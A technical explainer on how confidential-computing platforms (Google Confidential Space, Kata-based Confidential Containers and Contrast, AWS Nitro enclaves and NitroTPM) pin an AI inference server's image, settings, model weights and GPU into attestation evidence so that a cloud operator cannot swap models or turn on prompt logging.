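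The launcher appears to refuse to run a workload if the operator's settings violate the launch policy. In the version of the code on GoDoc, the `Verify` function compares the settings with the policy and returns an error for the first violation it finds. It doesn't return corrected settings that the launcher could use instead. According to Google Cloud, a launcher error on a production image produces return code 1 and stops the virtual machine.

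Two documented cases also end in failure. If the author requires non-root mode and the operator doesn't turn it on, the machine fails to launch the workload. A known fault also sometimes makes the launcher treat the GPU driver as impossible to install. The launcher then reports that it failed to get its launch settings, and the operator has to restart the machine. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the GoDoc version is so old that it supports only the labels for the command, environment and logs.

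The server never runs with the forbidden value, so the verifier doesn't need to know whether the launcher refuses to start the server or starts it without that value. The operator needs to know because, if the launcher refuses, a `tee-env-` variable left over from an earlier test will keep the server from starting.

### Pointing the server at another model

Suppose the author wants to offer several models with one image, and so moves the model's name from the command to an environment variable. The end of the Dockerfile becomes:

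```
ENV LOG_PROMPTS=0
ENV MODEL_NAME=model-a
LABEL "tee.launch_policy.allow_env_override"="MODEL_NAME"
ENTRYPOINT ["/app/serve"]
CMD []
```

The author publishes the new image's digest, `sha256:8b40...`. Users pay for model A, but the operator starts the server with `tee-env-MODEL_NAME=model-b`, a smaller model that is cheaper to run. The launch policy permits this, so the server starts normally. These are the claims with and without the change:

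| Claim | Author's defaults | Operator's change |
|---|---|---|
| `image_digest` | `sha256:8b40...` | `sha256:8b40...` |
| `args` | `["/app/serve"]` | `["/app/serve"]` |
| `env.MODEL_NAME` | `model-a` | `model-b` |
| `env.LOG_PROMPTS` | `0` | `0` |
| `env_override` | Empty or absent | `{"MODEL_NAME": "model-b"}` |

A verifier that checked only the digest would accept both. This condition accepts only the first, and belongs alongside the checks on the operating system and hardware:

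```
assertion.submods.container.image_digest == 'sha256:8b40...' &&
assertion.submods.container.env.MODEL_NAME == 'model-a'
```

The operator can't change `LOG_PROMPTS` because the label doesn't list it, and the digest covers both the label and the default value of 0. A verifier therefore needs to check `LOG_PROMPTS` only if they haven't read the labels.

The condition tests `env`, not `env_override`, so it doesn't matter who set the value. Google Cloud gives a stricter condition that rejects every change to the environment:

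```
size(assertion.submods.container.env_override) == 0
```

This would also reject an operator who set `MODEL_NAME` to `model-a`, the value it already had. The condition may also cause an error when the container has no overrides. The claim is absent from a sample token that Google publishes for such a container, and taking the size of a missing claim is an error in the language of these conditions. A verifier should test this condition against a real token before relying on it.

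Another of Google's examples compares the whole `env` claim with a fixed list of two variables. That would rarely work for a real server, because `env` can include variables that the operator didn't set. The sample token has six of these, including `PATH` and the machine's host name. Checking variables individually avoids this problem.

If the model's name had stayed in the command, the verifier could have used `args`:

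```
assertion.submods.container.args == ['/app/serve', '--model=model-a']
```

`cmd_override` contains the commands and parameters that the operator supplied in place of the image's own, although Google Cloud defines it as those "used in the workload image".

If the server uses the `MODEL_NAME` environment variable in a file path or download address, an operator might set a value that points to a location the image's author didn't intend. The server should accept only names from a list inside the image. Even then, the name doesn't show which weights the server loaded.

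### Policies at Google and at AWS

A condition on Google Cloud resources can test any of these claims, as can a user's own software that checks the token. Google's pages disagree on two of the values. For a debug image, `dbgstat` is `enable` on one page and `enabled` on another. The test `!= 'enable'` would admit debug images if the real value were `enabled`, so it is safer to require the production value, `disabled-since-boot`. For Intel's hardware protection, `hwmodel` is `INTEL_TDX` on one page and `GCP_INTEL_TDX` on another. Requiring the wrong one would only lock out legitimate machines.

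AWS policies can test much less. Suppose a hospital keeps patient records in AWS and wants to release them to the inference server in Confidential Space. The server requests a token in a special format, in which Google's attestation service puts some of the claims into principal tags, a form that AWS policies can read. Google Cloud shows tags for:

- the support attributes, name and version of the operating system;
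- the image digest, or the IDs of the keys that signed the image;
- the type of hardware protection;
- the project and the zone.

Google lists no tag for `args`, `env` or either override claim. The tags would therefore be identical whether the server was running model A or model B, and the hospital's policy would release the records in either case.

There is no tag for `dbgstat` either, so an AWS policy has to exclude debug machines by requiring `STABLE`. Pey and colleagues warn that without this check, the operator could run the workload on a debug image, take its token and use it to access the data. They found no existing control against this mistake and recommended clearer guidance for policy writers.

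Signature checks weaken the protection further, because an AWS policy that tests a signing key can't also test the digest. The author could sign a new image with looser launch policies, and the hospital's existing policy would accept it.

The simplest remedy is to remove the `allow_env_override` label and publish a separate image for each model. Each image has its own digest, which an AWS policy can check.

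The token's audience offers another way, though Google doesn't describe this use. The server chooses the audience, and an AWS policy can test it. The author could write the server to request a token for `https://hospital.example/model-a` only when it is running model A. A different program could request the same audience, but its digest would be wrong. The same reasoning applies to PCR16 on Nitro.

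### What the author should forbid

For the inference server, these labels leave the operator very little to change:

```
LABEL "tee.launch_policy.allow_cmd_override"="false"
LABEL "tee.launch_policy.allow_capabilities"="false"
LABEL "tee.launch_policy.allow_cgroups"="false"
LABEL "tee.launch_policy.log_redirect"="never"
LABEL "tee.launch_policy.monitoring_memory_allow"="never"
LABEL "tee.launch_policy.nonroot_container"="nonrootonly"
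```

The first three labels only restate the defaults, but they are worth including because they replace any looser labels from the base image. They would also keep the author's choice if Google changed a default in a launcher update.

Setting the log and memory labels to `never` blocks these features on debug machines too, so the author may want a separate image for testing. The finished image should omit `allow_env_override` and `allow_mount_destinations` unless the server needs them.

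The `nonrootonly` label works only with image 261001 or later. An operator could choose an older image that Google still supports, such as 260701, and its launcher would probably ignore the label. A verifier who wants to be sure of non-root mode should also require a recent operating system:

```
int(assertion.swversion[0]) >= 261001
```

The image also determines which network ports accept incoming connections, because Confidential Space blocks all ports except those the image lists with the `EXPOSE` instruction. The inference server needs `EXPOSE 443/tcp` for encrypted connections. Without `/tcp`, the machine would also open the port for UDP, another network protocol. A Dockerfile can't close a port that its base image has opened, so its author should check which ports the base image opens.

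## How do Kata-based Confidential Containers pin a workload?

Confidential Containers pins a workload with a set of rules called the agent policy. The virtual machine is generic, but a program inside it, the Kata agent, creates only the containers that the policy allows. The processor's signed evidence includes a hash that covers the policy, so a verifier can tell which containers the machine would accept. A Confidential Space token instead identifies the container that its virtual machine started.

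### Requests from an untrusted host

Confidential Containers is an open-source project of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation. It builds on Kata Containers, which runs containers inside virtual machines, and adds a trusted execution environment such as Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP. NVIDIA also uses Kata in its design for confidential GPU servers, according to its *Release Notes*.

Kubernetes deploys containers in pods. A pod is a group of containers that share resources, and a pod specification is the file that lists their images, commands and environment variables. In principle, an author can move an existing pod into a confidential virtual machine by changing one setting in this file, the runtime class. Kulke (2025), in *Measurement and Attestation Schemes for Container Sandboxes*, a talk at the open-source conference FOSDEM, traces what happens next:

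1. The operator sends the pod specification to the Kubernetes API server, which passes it to one of the machines in the cluster.
2. On that machine, a program called containerd asks the Kata shim to create the pod.
3. The shim starts a confidential virtual machine, with the Kata agent inside.
4. The shim sends the agent a series of requests, and the agent carries them out.

For a pod with one web server, the requests include creating a sandbox, copying in several files, and creating and starting two containers. Kulke explains in *Policing a Sandbox* that the extra container is a small one called `pause`, which every pod has.

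Only the agent runs inside the protected machine. Kubernetes, containerd and the shim run outside it, where the operator or cloud provider can tamper with them. The threat model in Edgeless Systems' *Security overview* includes cluster administrators and cloud employees who change a pod's environment variables and mounts, or use `kubectl exec`, the Kubernetes command that runs a program inside an existing container.

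### The same launch measurement for every workload

When the virtual machine starts, the processor measures its initial memory. According to Edgeless Systems' *Attestation in Contrast*, this memory includes the kernel, its command line and the first ramdisk. The container arrives later, so the launch measurement is the same whether the machine will run the approved inference server or a prompt-logging server.

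Confidential Space also has a generic operating system, so its launcher logs the container into a register. Kulke considers a similar log of the agent's requests but sees several difficulties. Some trusted execution environments have no registers that software can extend after launch. The requests' contents depend on the cluster, so a verifier couldn't predict them, and it would also have to determine the effect of every request. Google's launcher avoids most of these difficulties because it starts one container and records only eleven types of event.

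The project chose to put a policy inside the virtual machine instead of restricting Kubernetes itself to a few predictable operations. Restricting Kubernetes would take a lot of work because its interface is very large and keeps growing.

### Why a pod specification is hard to pin

Kubernetes changes the pod specification before it reaches the agent, so the policy can't simply be a hash of the specification the author wrote.

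Some of the changes are routine. If the cluster has a service named `billing`, Kubernetes may give the inference server a variable such as `BILLING_SERVICE_HOST=10.0.0.7` so that the server can find that service. The author can't know this address in advance, and it may differ in another cluster. Clusters can also have admission controllers, programs that check or modify pod specifications before Kubernetes acts on them. A company might use one to add a monitoring container to every pod.

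Kulke thinks the added variables may be tolerable but the admission controllers are not. A pod specification describes what the user wants to run, and a malicious cluster could use the same mechanism to run something else.

A policy therefore fixes the values that matter, such as the image digest, and uses patterns for those that can vary. This regular expression accepts the address of any service:

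```
^[A-Z0-9_]+_SERVICE_HOST=[0-9.]+$
```

The `^` and `$` make the pattern apply to the whole string. Without them, the pattern would accept any string that contained a match.

Every pattern gives the operator some freedom. If the inference server sent error reports to the address in `ERRORS_SERVICE_HOST`, the operator could set it to their own machine's address, and the policy would accept it. The author should either leave that variable out of the pattern or have the server check the identity of whatever it connects to.

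### Generating the policy

Authors rarely write a full policy by hand. Kata Containers supplies a tool, `genpolicy`, which reads the pod specification and writes a matching policy in Rego, a language for access rules. The author runs

```
genpolicy -y pod.yaml > policy.rego
```

and then reviews the result. Both Kata Containers' *Agent Policy generation tool* and Confidential Containers' *Init-Data* warn users not to skip the review, because the tool has to infer what they intended.

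*Deep Dive*, an article about Microsoft's version of Confidential Containers, describes three parts of a generated policy. The rules describe how to check each type of request and are the same for every pod. The data section contains the expected values for a particular pod. The defaults apply when no rule allows a request.

The following fragment is a much shorter, illustrative policy for the inference server. It puts the expected values directly into the rule.

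```rego
package agent_policy

default CreateContainerRequest := false
default ExecProcessRequest := false

allowed_env := [
  "^LOG_PROMPTS=0$",
  "^PATH=/usr/local/bin:/usr/bin:/bin$",
  "^[A-Z0-9_]+_SERVICE_HOST=[0-9.]+$"
]

CreateContainerRequest if {
  some storage in input.storages
  storage.source == "registry.example/inference-server@sha256:5d1e..."

  input.OCI.Process.Args == ["/app/serve", "--model=model-a"]

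  "LOG_PROMPTS=0" in input.OCI.Process.Env
  every variable in input.OCI.Process.Env {
    some pattern in allowed_env
    regex.match(pattern, variable)
  }
}
```

`input` is the request from the shim. The rule allows the request only if every condition between the outer braces holds. A working policy would also need a rule for the `pause` container, permission for routine requests such as starting a container, and patterns for other variables that Kubernetes adds.

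### A request that passes and one that fails

Suppose the operator deploys the server twice, the second time with prompt logging turned on. The shim sends these two requests:

| Part of the request | Normal deployment | With prompt logging |
|---|---|---|
| Image | `inference-server@sha256:5d1e...` | `inference-server@sha256:5d1e...` |
| Arguments | `/app/serve`, `--model=model-a` | `/app/serve`, `--model=model-a` |
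| Variables | `LOG_PROMPTS=0`, `PATH=...`, `BILLING_SERVICE_HOST=10.0.0.7` | `LOG_PROMPTS=1`, `PATH=...`, `BILLING_SERVICE_HOST=10.0.0.7` |
| Result | Allowed | Refused |

Before acting on a request, the agent passes the request's contents to a rule engine. For the normal deployment, the image address and arguments match, `LOG_PROMPTS=0` is present, and each of the three variables fits a pattern, so the rule returns true and the agent creates the container.

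When prompt logging is on, the image and arguments still match, but `LOG_PROMPTS=0` is missing from the list of variables, and `LOG_PROMPTS=1` doesn't fit any pattern. The engine looks for another rule named `CreateContainerRequest`, finds none, and returns the default, `false`. The agent rejects the request, and Kubernetes shows the operator an error that ends "CreateContainerRequest is blocked by policy".

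The attempt doesn't change the machine's evidence, because the policy is still the same. The evidence doesn't need to change, since the server with prompt logging never starts.

The policy also applies after the container has started. Kulke tested this on a web server whose policy allowed `kubectl exec` to run `whoami` but not `ls`. Running `whoami` printed the user's name, and running `ls` produced an error. For demonstration, the policy also allowed a command that prints the machine's attestation token. Kulke advises against this in real use, since the token can unlock secrets.

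Short policies like these can leave a lot unchecked. The sample policy from Confidential Containers fixes an image digest and restricts `kubectl exec`, but doesn't check arguments or environment variables. If the inference server used this policy with only the digest changed, the operator could start the server with `LOG_PROMPTS=1` or replace its command with a shell.

The fragment above is stricter but doesn't check mounts, so the operator could still hide the server's list of blocked topics in `/app/config`. According to *Deep Dive*, the full rule for creating containers also compares storage, mounts and security settings, which is a good reason to start from `genpolicy`'s output.

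### How the hash of the policy gets into the evidence

The policy reaches the virtual machine through the operator's cluster, so the operator could replace it on the way. Confidential Containers prevents this with initdata, a file of settings whose hash becomes part of the evidence. It looks like this:

```toml
version = "0.1.0"
algorithm = "sha256"

[data]
"policy.rego" = '''
(the agent policy)
'''
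"aa.toml" = '''
(address of the attestation service)
'''
"cdh.toml" = '''
(address of the service that releases keys)
'''
```

The author compresses the file, encodes it as text and adds it to the pod specification as an annotation, a free-form note that Kubernetes passes along. On the host, Kata hashes the file and starts the virtual machine with the hash in a field that the processor will include in its signed evidence. If h is the SHA-256 hash of the file, the rules in the *Initdata Specification* give these values:

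| Platform | Field | Value |
|---|---|---|
| AMD SEV-SNP | HOSTDATA (32 bytes) | h |
| Intel TDX | MRCONFIGID (48 bytes) | h followed by 16 zero bytes |
| Virtual TPM | PCR 8 | SHA-256 of 32 zero bytes followed by h |

The author can choose SHA-384 or SHA-512 instead. A hash that is too long for the field loses its last bytes, so a SHA-384 hash fits exactly on TDX but keeps only its first 32 bytes on SEV-SNP. A Red Hat bug report describes an initdata check that failed because the instructions mixed two hash functions and referred to PCRs on machines that have none.

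On TDX and SEV-SNP, software in the virtual machine hashes the initdata it has received and compares the result with the field. If the operator replaces the policy with one that allows `LOG_PROMPTS=1` but leaves the original hash in the field, the values differ and the pod doesn't start. If the operator also replaces the hash, the pod starts, but the signed evidence contains the wrong hash and the verifier withholds the key.

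A verifier has to check the launch measurement as well as this hash. Otherwise, the operator could put the approved hash in the field but start a modified virtual machine whose agent ignores the policy. PCR 13 in Confidential Space depends on the boot measurements for the same reason.

Kulke considers a simpler design, in which the virtual machine hashes the initdata and keeps the hash in its own memory. A malicious container might break out of its confinement, change the hash, and obtain secrets meant for a stricter policy. Software can't change HOSTDATA or MRCONFIGID after launch. It can extend PCR 8 again, but can't return it to the approved value.

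The virtual TPM method relies more on the software in the machine, since a program called the Attestation Agent extends PCR 8 after the machine has started. In Kulke's test, the register's value began `765156ed`, and the attestation service had that value on its list of accepted ones. (Confidential Space uses PCR 8 for the kernel command line, so the two can't be compared.)

According to Red Hat's *Release notes*, a pod annotation could override the agent policy in an early release, and attestation did not verify the annotation. An operator could therefore have supplied a permissive policy without a verifier detecting it.

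### What the verifier compares

A user of the inference server can get the initdata file from its author, read the policy, and hash the file to find the expected value. The hash covers the exact text, so converting the file from TOML to JSON changes the hash. It also covers the addresses of the attestation and key services, so two companies with identical policies but different key services get different hashes.

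Verifiers can also check the contents of the initdata instead of its hash. The project's attestation service checks the initdata against the hardware evidence and copies its contents into token claims. The key service then applies a resource policy, which specifies the secrets each workload can receive. Confidential Containers' *Policies* distinguishes this from the agent policy, which operates inside the virtual machine. The model's owner needs both. If the agent policy is strict but the resource policy ignores initdata, the key service would also give the model's key to a machine with a permissive agent policy.

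The operator may add the initdata. CNCF's *Automating Confidential Containers (CoCo) infrastructure with Kyverno* (2026) describes a setup in which the team that runs the cluster prepares the initdata and Kyverno, an admission controller, helps deploy it. This saves application developers some work, but they are still responsible for verifying the pod specification through the agent policy.

The host can read initdata in plain text, and so can anyone in the cluster with permission to view the pod. Edgeless Systems' *Policies* warns that this can expose passwords, because a generated policy contains the expected value of each environment variable, including those from Kubernetes Secrets.

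### Permissive, missing and default policies

If the policy allowed every request, the operator could use `kubectl exec` to open a shell in the inference server and look for prompts. They could also start the server with `LOG_PROMPTS=1` or run a different image. The launch measurement would be normal in each case, so a verifier that checked nothing else would send the prompts.

According to Kata Containers' *Kata Agent Policy*, a standard build of Kata leaves out the policy feature, and a build that includes it comes with a policy that allows all requests by default. This may be because many people use Kata without confidential computing. They trust the host, so a strict policy would only get in their way.

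Red Hat, which sells a version of Confidential Containers for its OpenShift platform, has moved to a stricter default. It announced that version 1.11 would block `oc exec`, OpenShift's equivalent of `kubectl exec`, unless a developer turned on a debug mode. Its work item for the change, *Implement 'Secure by Default' Kata Agent Policy for all CoCo Deployments*, is marked "Done". However, Red Hat's *Configure*, part of the documentation for version 1.12, still warns against using "the default permissive Kata Agent policy" in production and tells users to disable at least `ExecProcessRequest`. The warning may be out of date, but users who always supply their own policy don't have to rely on the default.

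They need to do so anyway to pin a workload. Every customer gets the same default, so it can't contain the inference server's digest or its `--model=model-a` argument. Blocking `oc exec` stops an administrator from running commands in the server, but it doesn't determine which server starts.

A missing policy can be safer than a permissive one. An agent with policy support refuses any type of request for which its policy has neither a rule nor a default. In a fault reported to Red Hat, initdata without a `policy.rego` entry left the machine without even the built-in default policy, and the pod failed to start. Such a failure inconveniences the operator but doesn't expose any prompts. An agent built without policy support is dangerous because it can't use a policy to refuse requests, and a verifier can exclude it only by checking the launch measurement.

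Even a strict policy works only if the agent and the rules handle each request correctly. Kulke warns that policy writers have to follow changes in Kata's interface closely, because developers who extend it for other uses can accidentally open new routes for attack. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-41326* (2026), a flaw in how Kata versions 3.4.0 to 3.28.0 restricted file copying let an untrusted host overwrite programs inside the guest. Version 3.29.0 fixed the flaw.

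Version 4.0.0 followed on 22 July 2026. Its main change is a new default runtime written in Rust (Vancsa, 2026, *Kata Containers 4.0.0 Brings You a New Rust Runtime*). The runtime is the part of Kata that runs on the host, outside the protected machine, so a verifier doesn't have to trust the new version any more than the old one.

### A stricter deployment: Contrast

Contrast, a product from Edgeless Systems, uses the same parts but requires a policy for every pod. Its command-line tool generates the policies from the pod specifications and images, then writes a manifest, a file that lists the accepted launch measurements and initdata hashes. A service called the Coordinator, which also runs in a confidential virtual machine, compares each new pod's evidence with the manifest and gives the pod a certificate only if both values match. Once users have verified the Coordinator and its manifest,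 they can rely on the certificates instead of checking each pod's evidence.

The tool contains the expected measurements of the Coordinator, so users need a genuine copy. Policy authors must also generate policies on a computer they trust. An operator who could alter the pod specification before that step would get a valid policy for the altered version.

For the inference server, a policy from Contrast prevents the operator from changing the command, adding unexpected variables or using a different image. The operator also can't run additional processes in the container or send data to its standard input. Edgeless Systems lists some things that the policy doesn't check:

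- The operator can leave out a variable. If the server logs prompts whenever `LOG_PROMPTS` is missing, the operator can turn on logging by removing the variable. The author should make the server treat a missing value as 0. The fragment above avoids the problem by requiring `LOG_PROMPTS=0` to be present.
- Apart from the container's root file system, the contents of volumes have no integrity protection. If the server reads its list of blocked topics from a Kubernetes ConfigMap, which holds settings outside the image, the operator can edit the list.
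- The operator can start the containers in any order, or leave some out.

The last of these matters if the author relies on one container to check something for another. Suppose a small container inspects the server's settings and exits, and the server should start only if the inspection succeeds. The operator can skip the small container and start the server directly. Kulke attributes this kind of problem to the policy, which keeps no record of earlier requests and so can't require one container to run before another. In early 2025, developers were working on policies that keep such a record. An author who can't rely on one should put the inspection in the server's own startup code, which the image digest covers.

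## Can the model weights and the GPU be brought inside the measurement?

An author can bring the weights inside the measurement in all three systems, with some extra work. GPUs are harder to include. Confidential Space and Kata-based Confidential Containers can both supply evidence about a GPU, but a Nitro enclave can't use one. AWS's alternative is to attest a whole virtual machine with GPUs attached.

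The weights need extra work because PCR0, `image_digest` and the digest in an agent policy don't cover files that the server downloads after it starts.

### Three ways to bind the weights

The simplest way to include the weights in the measurement is to store them in the image. A verifier who checks the digest or the PCRs then knows exactly which weights the server has. But this makes the image larger, and each version of the model needs a new image. Anyone who can download the image also gets the weights, so this method suits open-weight models.

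An author can instead keep the weights outside and put only their hash in the image. The server checks the download before using it:

```
expected = "77ab..."          # fixed in the image
weights = download(address)
if sha256(weights) != expected:
    stop
load(weights)
```

The verifier learns as much as with the first method, but only if somebody has read the code and confirmed that the server stops when the hashes differ. The server should hash the same bytes that it loads. If it hashed a file on remote storage and then read the file again, an attacker could swap the file between the two reads. The server should also check the hash before it parses the file, because some older model formats can contain executable code.

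A model usually consists of several files, including a configuration and a tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model reads. Changing either can change the model's answers. The author can list the hash of every file, much as a container's manifest lists the hashes of its layers, and put the hash of that list in the image.

The third method is to encrypt the weights and release the key only to the measured image. AWS demonstrates this with MedGemma 4B, a medical language model from Google. A script encrypts the model and stores it in a bucket. The enclave gets the key from KMS and loads the decrypted weights into llama.cpp, which can run language models on CPUs. Setup takes about ten minutes on a `c7i.12xlarge` instance.

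Key release protects the model's owner but gives a user little evidence of which model is running, because whoever holds the key can later encrypt different weights with it. An operator might also supply both the weights and a key of their own, as in the attack on KMS replies that Trail of Bits described. To identify the model, the server should also check a hash of the decrypted weights.

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, treats confidential data and a confidential model as separate goals that need separate designs. AWS's demonstration illustrates the difference, because it protects the weights but saves every prompt and response in a database outside the enclave. It also runs the enclave in debug mode, so KMS would refuse the request if the key policy required the real PCR values. AWS describes the project as educational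 and unsuitable for production. Anyone who adapts it should turn debug mode off and test that KMS refuses a modified image.

| Method | What a user can conclude | Who can read the weights | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in the image | The server has these exact files | Anyone with the image | Large image, and a new one for each model version |
| Hash in the image | The same, if the code enforces the check | Anyone with access to the storage | Code review, hashing at every start, and a new image for each model version |
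| Key release | Little about which model it is, without a hash check | The key's owner and approved servers | A key service, whose policy must change with each new image |

### How much space the weights need

MedGemma also comes in a version with 27 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, the weights take up

27 × 10⁹ × 2 bytes = 54 GB

On Nitro, an image with these weights would be slightly larger than 54 GB. Under the rule that an enclave needs at least four times as much memory as the size of its image file, the enclave would need at least 4 × 54 = 216 GB. That memory comes from the parent instance, which also needs some of its own. The `c7i.12xlarge` in AWS's demonstration has only 96 GiB in total.

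In Confidential Space, the image goes onto a disk, which is much cheaper than memory. The disk may need to hold both the downloaded layers and the unpacked files. Weights hardly compress, so together these would take about 108 GB. The integrity data for a disk of that size takes up about 1 GB of memory. According to Google Cloud, the operating system has automatically resized its partition to fit the disk since image 240402, released in May 2024.

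The table compares three versions of the model. It leaves out the rest of the image and the time needed to unpack it, and the network speeds are only examples.

| | 4B at 16 bits | 27B at 4 bits | 27B at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 8 GB | 13.5 GB | 54 GB |
| Minimum memory for a Nitro enclave | 32 GB | 54 GB | 216 GB |
| Confidential Space disk, with both copies | 16 GB | 27 GB | 108 GB |
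| Download at 10 gigabits per second | 6 seconds | 11 seconds | 43 seconds |
| Download at 1 gigabit per second | 1 minute 4 seconds | 1 minute 48 seconds | 7 minutes 12 seconds |

A Confidential Space machine has to repeat the download whenever it restarts, because it creates a new disk key at each boot and can't read the old copy.

Confidential Containers also downloads the image inside the virtual machine. NVIDIA warns that a large image can take longer than Kubernetes' default limit of two minutes, and tells users to allow more than five. The largest image in the table would take more than five minutes to download at 1 gigabit per second.

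Keeping the weights outside the image greatly reduces the memory a Nitro enclave needs. The 54 GB of weights still have to fit in memory, but the fourfold rule then applies only to the small server image. Even if the enclave briefly held both an encrypted and a decrypted copy of the weights, they would take up 108 GB, half of the 216 GB needed with the weights inside the image. In exchange, the enclave has to hash the weights at each start, which would take 54 seconds at 1 GB per second.

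### Recording the hash at run time

An image meant to serve many models can't hard-code a single model's hash, so the server has to report the hash of whichever model it loaded.

On Nitro, the server can record the hash in PCR16 and lock the register, as it would for a setting from outside the image.

Confidential Space has no equivalent. Google Cloud's list of token claims includes none for model weights or for a register that the workload fills, so even if the server could extend a register, the value wouldn't reach the verifier.

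The server could put the hash in one of the token's six nonces instead, although Google doesn't describe this use. The text `weights:` followed by 64 hexadecimal characters is 72 characters long, which satisfies both of Google's published length limits. The claim might look like this:

```json
"eat_nonce": ["9f2c61d07be4a358", "weights:77ab..."]
```

The server would have to reject any nonce from outside that starts with `weights:`. Otherwise, an operator running model B could send a nonce that contains the hash of model A. If the server copied it into the token next to the real hash, a verifier who only looked for model A's hash would find it.

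A nonce is also weaker than a locked register because, as with user data on Nitro, an attacker who took over the server after startup could report any hash.

### Why a Nitro enclave has no GPU

AWS's current user guide doesn't describe a way to attach a GPU to an enclave. QEMU's version of the enclave machine has only memory, processors and the devices that use the enclave's local socket.

AWS decided against adding GPUs to enclaves. According to *AWS re:Invent 2025*, a machine-made transcript by Kazuya, product manager William Yap said at the December 2025 conference that customers wanted GPUs, networking and storage. An enclave with all of these would have started to look like an ordinary instance, so AWS brought attestation to ordinary instances instead.

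Some GPU instances can be the parent of an enclave, but the GPU stays with the parent. If the inference server in the enclave sent its calculations to that GPU, the operator could read the prompts and weights. An enclave can therefore run the model safely only on its own CPUs, as AWS's demonstration with MedGemma does. AWS doesn't report how fast the model runs there.

### NitroTPM: attesting a whole instance

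AWS (2025) made EC2 instance attestation generally available on 23 September 2025. EC2 is the service through which AWS rents out virtual machines, called instances. Each instance starts from an Amazon Machine Image (AMI), a disk image with an operating system and other software, and the new service measures this image with NitroTPM, AWS's virtual TPM. AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance attestation* describes the process:

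1. The author builds an attestable AMI. The build produces reference measurements, which cover all the software and settings in the image.
2. The operator starts an instance from the AMI with NitroTPM turned on.
3. Software in the instance requests an attestation document, which the Nitro Hypervisor signs.
4. KMS or another verifier compares the document with the reference measurements before releasing a key, as with an enclave.

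The document resembles an enclave's, but registers with the same number have different contents. The NitroTPM column follows AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents*.

| Register | Nitro enclave | NitroTPM |
|---|---|---|
| PCR0 | Everything in the image file that boots | A constant |
| PCR1 | Kernel, command line, boot ramdisk | A constant |
| PCR2 | Application | Extra or pluggable firmware code |
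| PCR3 | Parent's access role | Settings for that firmware |
| PCR4 | Parent's instance ID | Programs that start the operating system |
| PCR7 | No documented use | Secure Boot policy |
| PCR8 | Certificate that signed the image | Reserved for the operating system |
| PCR12 | No documented use | Command line of the boot program |
| PCR16 | Free for the application | Debugging |
| PCR23 | Free for the application | Application support |

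In NitroTPM, PCR0 can't be used to identify software, although it is the most important register in an enclave. AWS keeps PCR0 and PCR1 constant in NitroTPM so that it can update its early boot code without breaking customers' policies. A verifier that checked only those two registers would accept an instance running any software.

A verifier needs to check both PCR4 and PCR12. PCR4 contains the hash of the boot program, which itself contains hashes that restrict what software it can load. PCR4's single value can therefore cover the whole image, much as a root hash on the kernel command line does in Confidential Space. PCR12 shows whether someone changed the command line, for example to start a shell instead of the inference server.

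A verifier can check PCR7 instead if the author signs the boot program and uses Secure Boot, which refuses programs without an approved signature. PCR7 stays the same when the author signs a new version, but old versions still pass too, which is also a weakness of an enclave's PCR8. AWS says that blocking old versions requires a new certificate, a new AMI and a new key policy.

An attestable AMI can contain the weights as well as the server. The weights stay on disk, so the fourfold memory rule for enclaves doesn't apply, and PCR4 should cover them along with the rest of the AMI. If the server downloads the weights, it needs to check their hash, as in an enclave.

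A hash of downloaded weights would be safer in a register between PCR8 and PCR15 that the operating system doesn't use than in PCR23, since only a restart clears those registers. The usual standard for TPMs in PCs lets software reset PCR23 while the machine is running, and AWS doesn't say whether NitroTPM differs. An attacker who took over the instance might therefore be able to reset PCR23 and record the hash of the approved model.

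### What the instance's evidence leaves out

An enclave shuts the operator out by design, but an instance does so only if the author of its machine image (AMI) removes every way in. The measurements would be equally valid for an AMI that gave the operator a remote login, so a user has to read the AMI's description as well as compare hashes to know whether the operator can reach the prompts. Yap recommends leaving out login software, installing only the packages the workload needs, adding a firewall, making file systems read-only, and restricting administration to a few authenticated and logged commands. AWS supplies a sample image description that takes this approach.

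In return, the server can use a GPU. AWS's *Requirements for using NitroTPM with Amazon EC2 instances* lists several families with NVIDIA GPUs, including P5 and P6-B200, and instances with AWS's own Trainium2 chips. P6-B200 instances can't be the parent of an enclave, so of AWS's two routes, they support only whole-instance attestation. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026), a set of slides by an Amazon engineer, also presents attestable AMIs as the way to protect AI workloads.

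The evidence covers the GPU driver because the driver is part of the AMI. AWS describes no register specifically for the GPU's firmware or security mode, and the document contains no signed statement from the GPU. Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish accelerators that have their own encryption and attestation from ordinary ones that a system attaches to a protected environment on the CPU. AWS's design resembles the second kind. The user relies on the Nitro System to keep others away from the GPU.

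AWS's presenters said the speed of virtualized Nitro instances is within a single-digit percentage of an unvirtualized machine's. This general comparison did not measure AI inference.

### One H100 in Confidential Space

Confidential Space uses the GPU's own protection. NVIDIA's H100 has a confidential mode in which it encrypts traffic between itself and the CPU and can prove its state with a signature. The server decrypts the prompt inside the protected virtual machine and then encrypts it again for the GPU, so a verifier needs evidence about both the virtual machine and the GPU.

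Google supports only the `a3-highgpu-1g` machine type, which has one H100. Support became generally available in April 2026 with image 260400, and Google Cloud's release notes up to August list no other GPU. The `cc_feature` claim is always `SPT` (single GPU passthrough), meaning the virtual machine has one whole GPU to itself.

An H100 has 80 GB of memory. MedGemma 27B at 16 bits would take up 54 GB, leaving 26 GB for the data the server needs while answering. Pattern Labs and Anthropic estimate that the largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters. A model with one trillion parameters, at one byte each, needs 1,000 GB, far more than one H100 has.

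The claim `cc_mode` has three possible values:

| Value | Meaning | Should a verifier accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| `ON` | The H100's confidential features are fully active | Yes |
| `OFF` | None of them is active | No |
| `DEVTOOLS` | The GPU works as in `ON`, but without the security protections | Only for testing |

Google notes that `cc_mode` attests only to the driver, not to the whole device. A separate list, `gpus`, describes the device with its model, two identifying numbers, its driver version and the version of its VBIOS, the firmware that starts the GPU. A verifier can check these along with the mode, using the form that Google Cloud gives for such conditions:

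```
assertion.submods.nvidia_gpu.cc_mode == 'ON' &&
assertion.submods.nvidia_gpu.gpus[0].hwmodel == 'GCP_NVIDIA_H100' &&
assertion.submods.nvidia_gpu.gpus[0].driver_version in ['590.48.01'] &&
assertion.submods.nvidia_gpu.gpus[0].vbios_version in ['96.00.CF.00.01']
```

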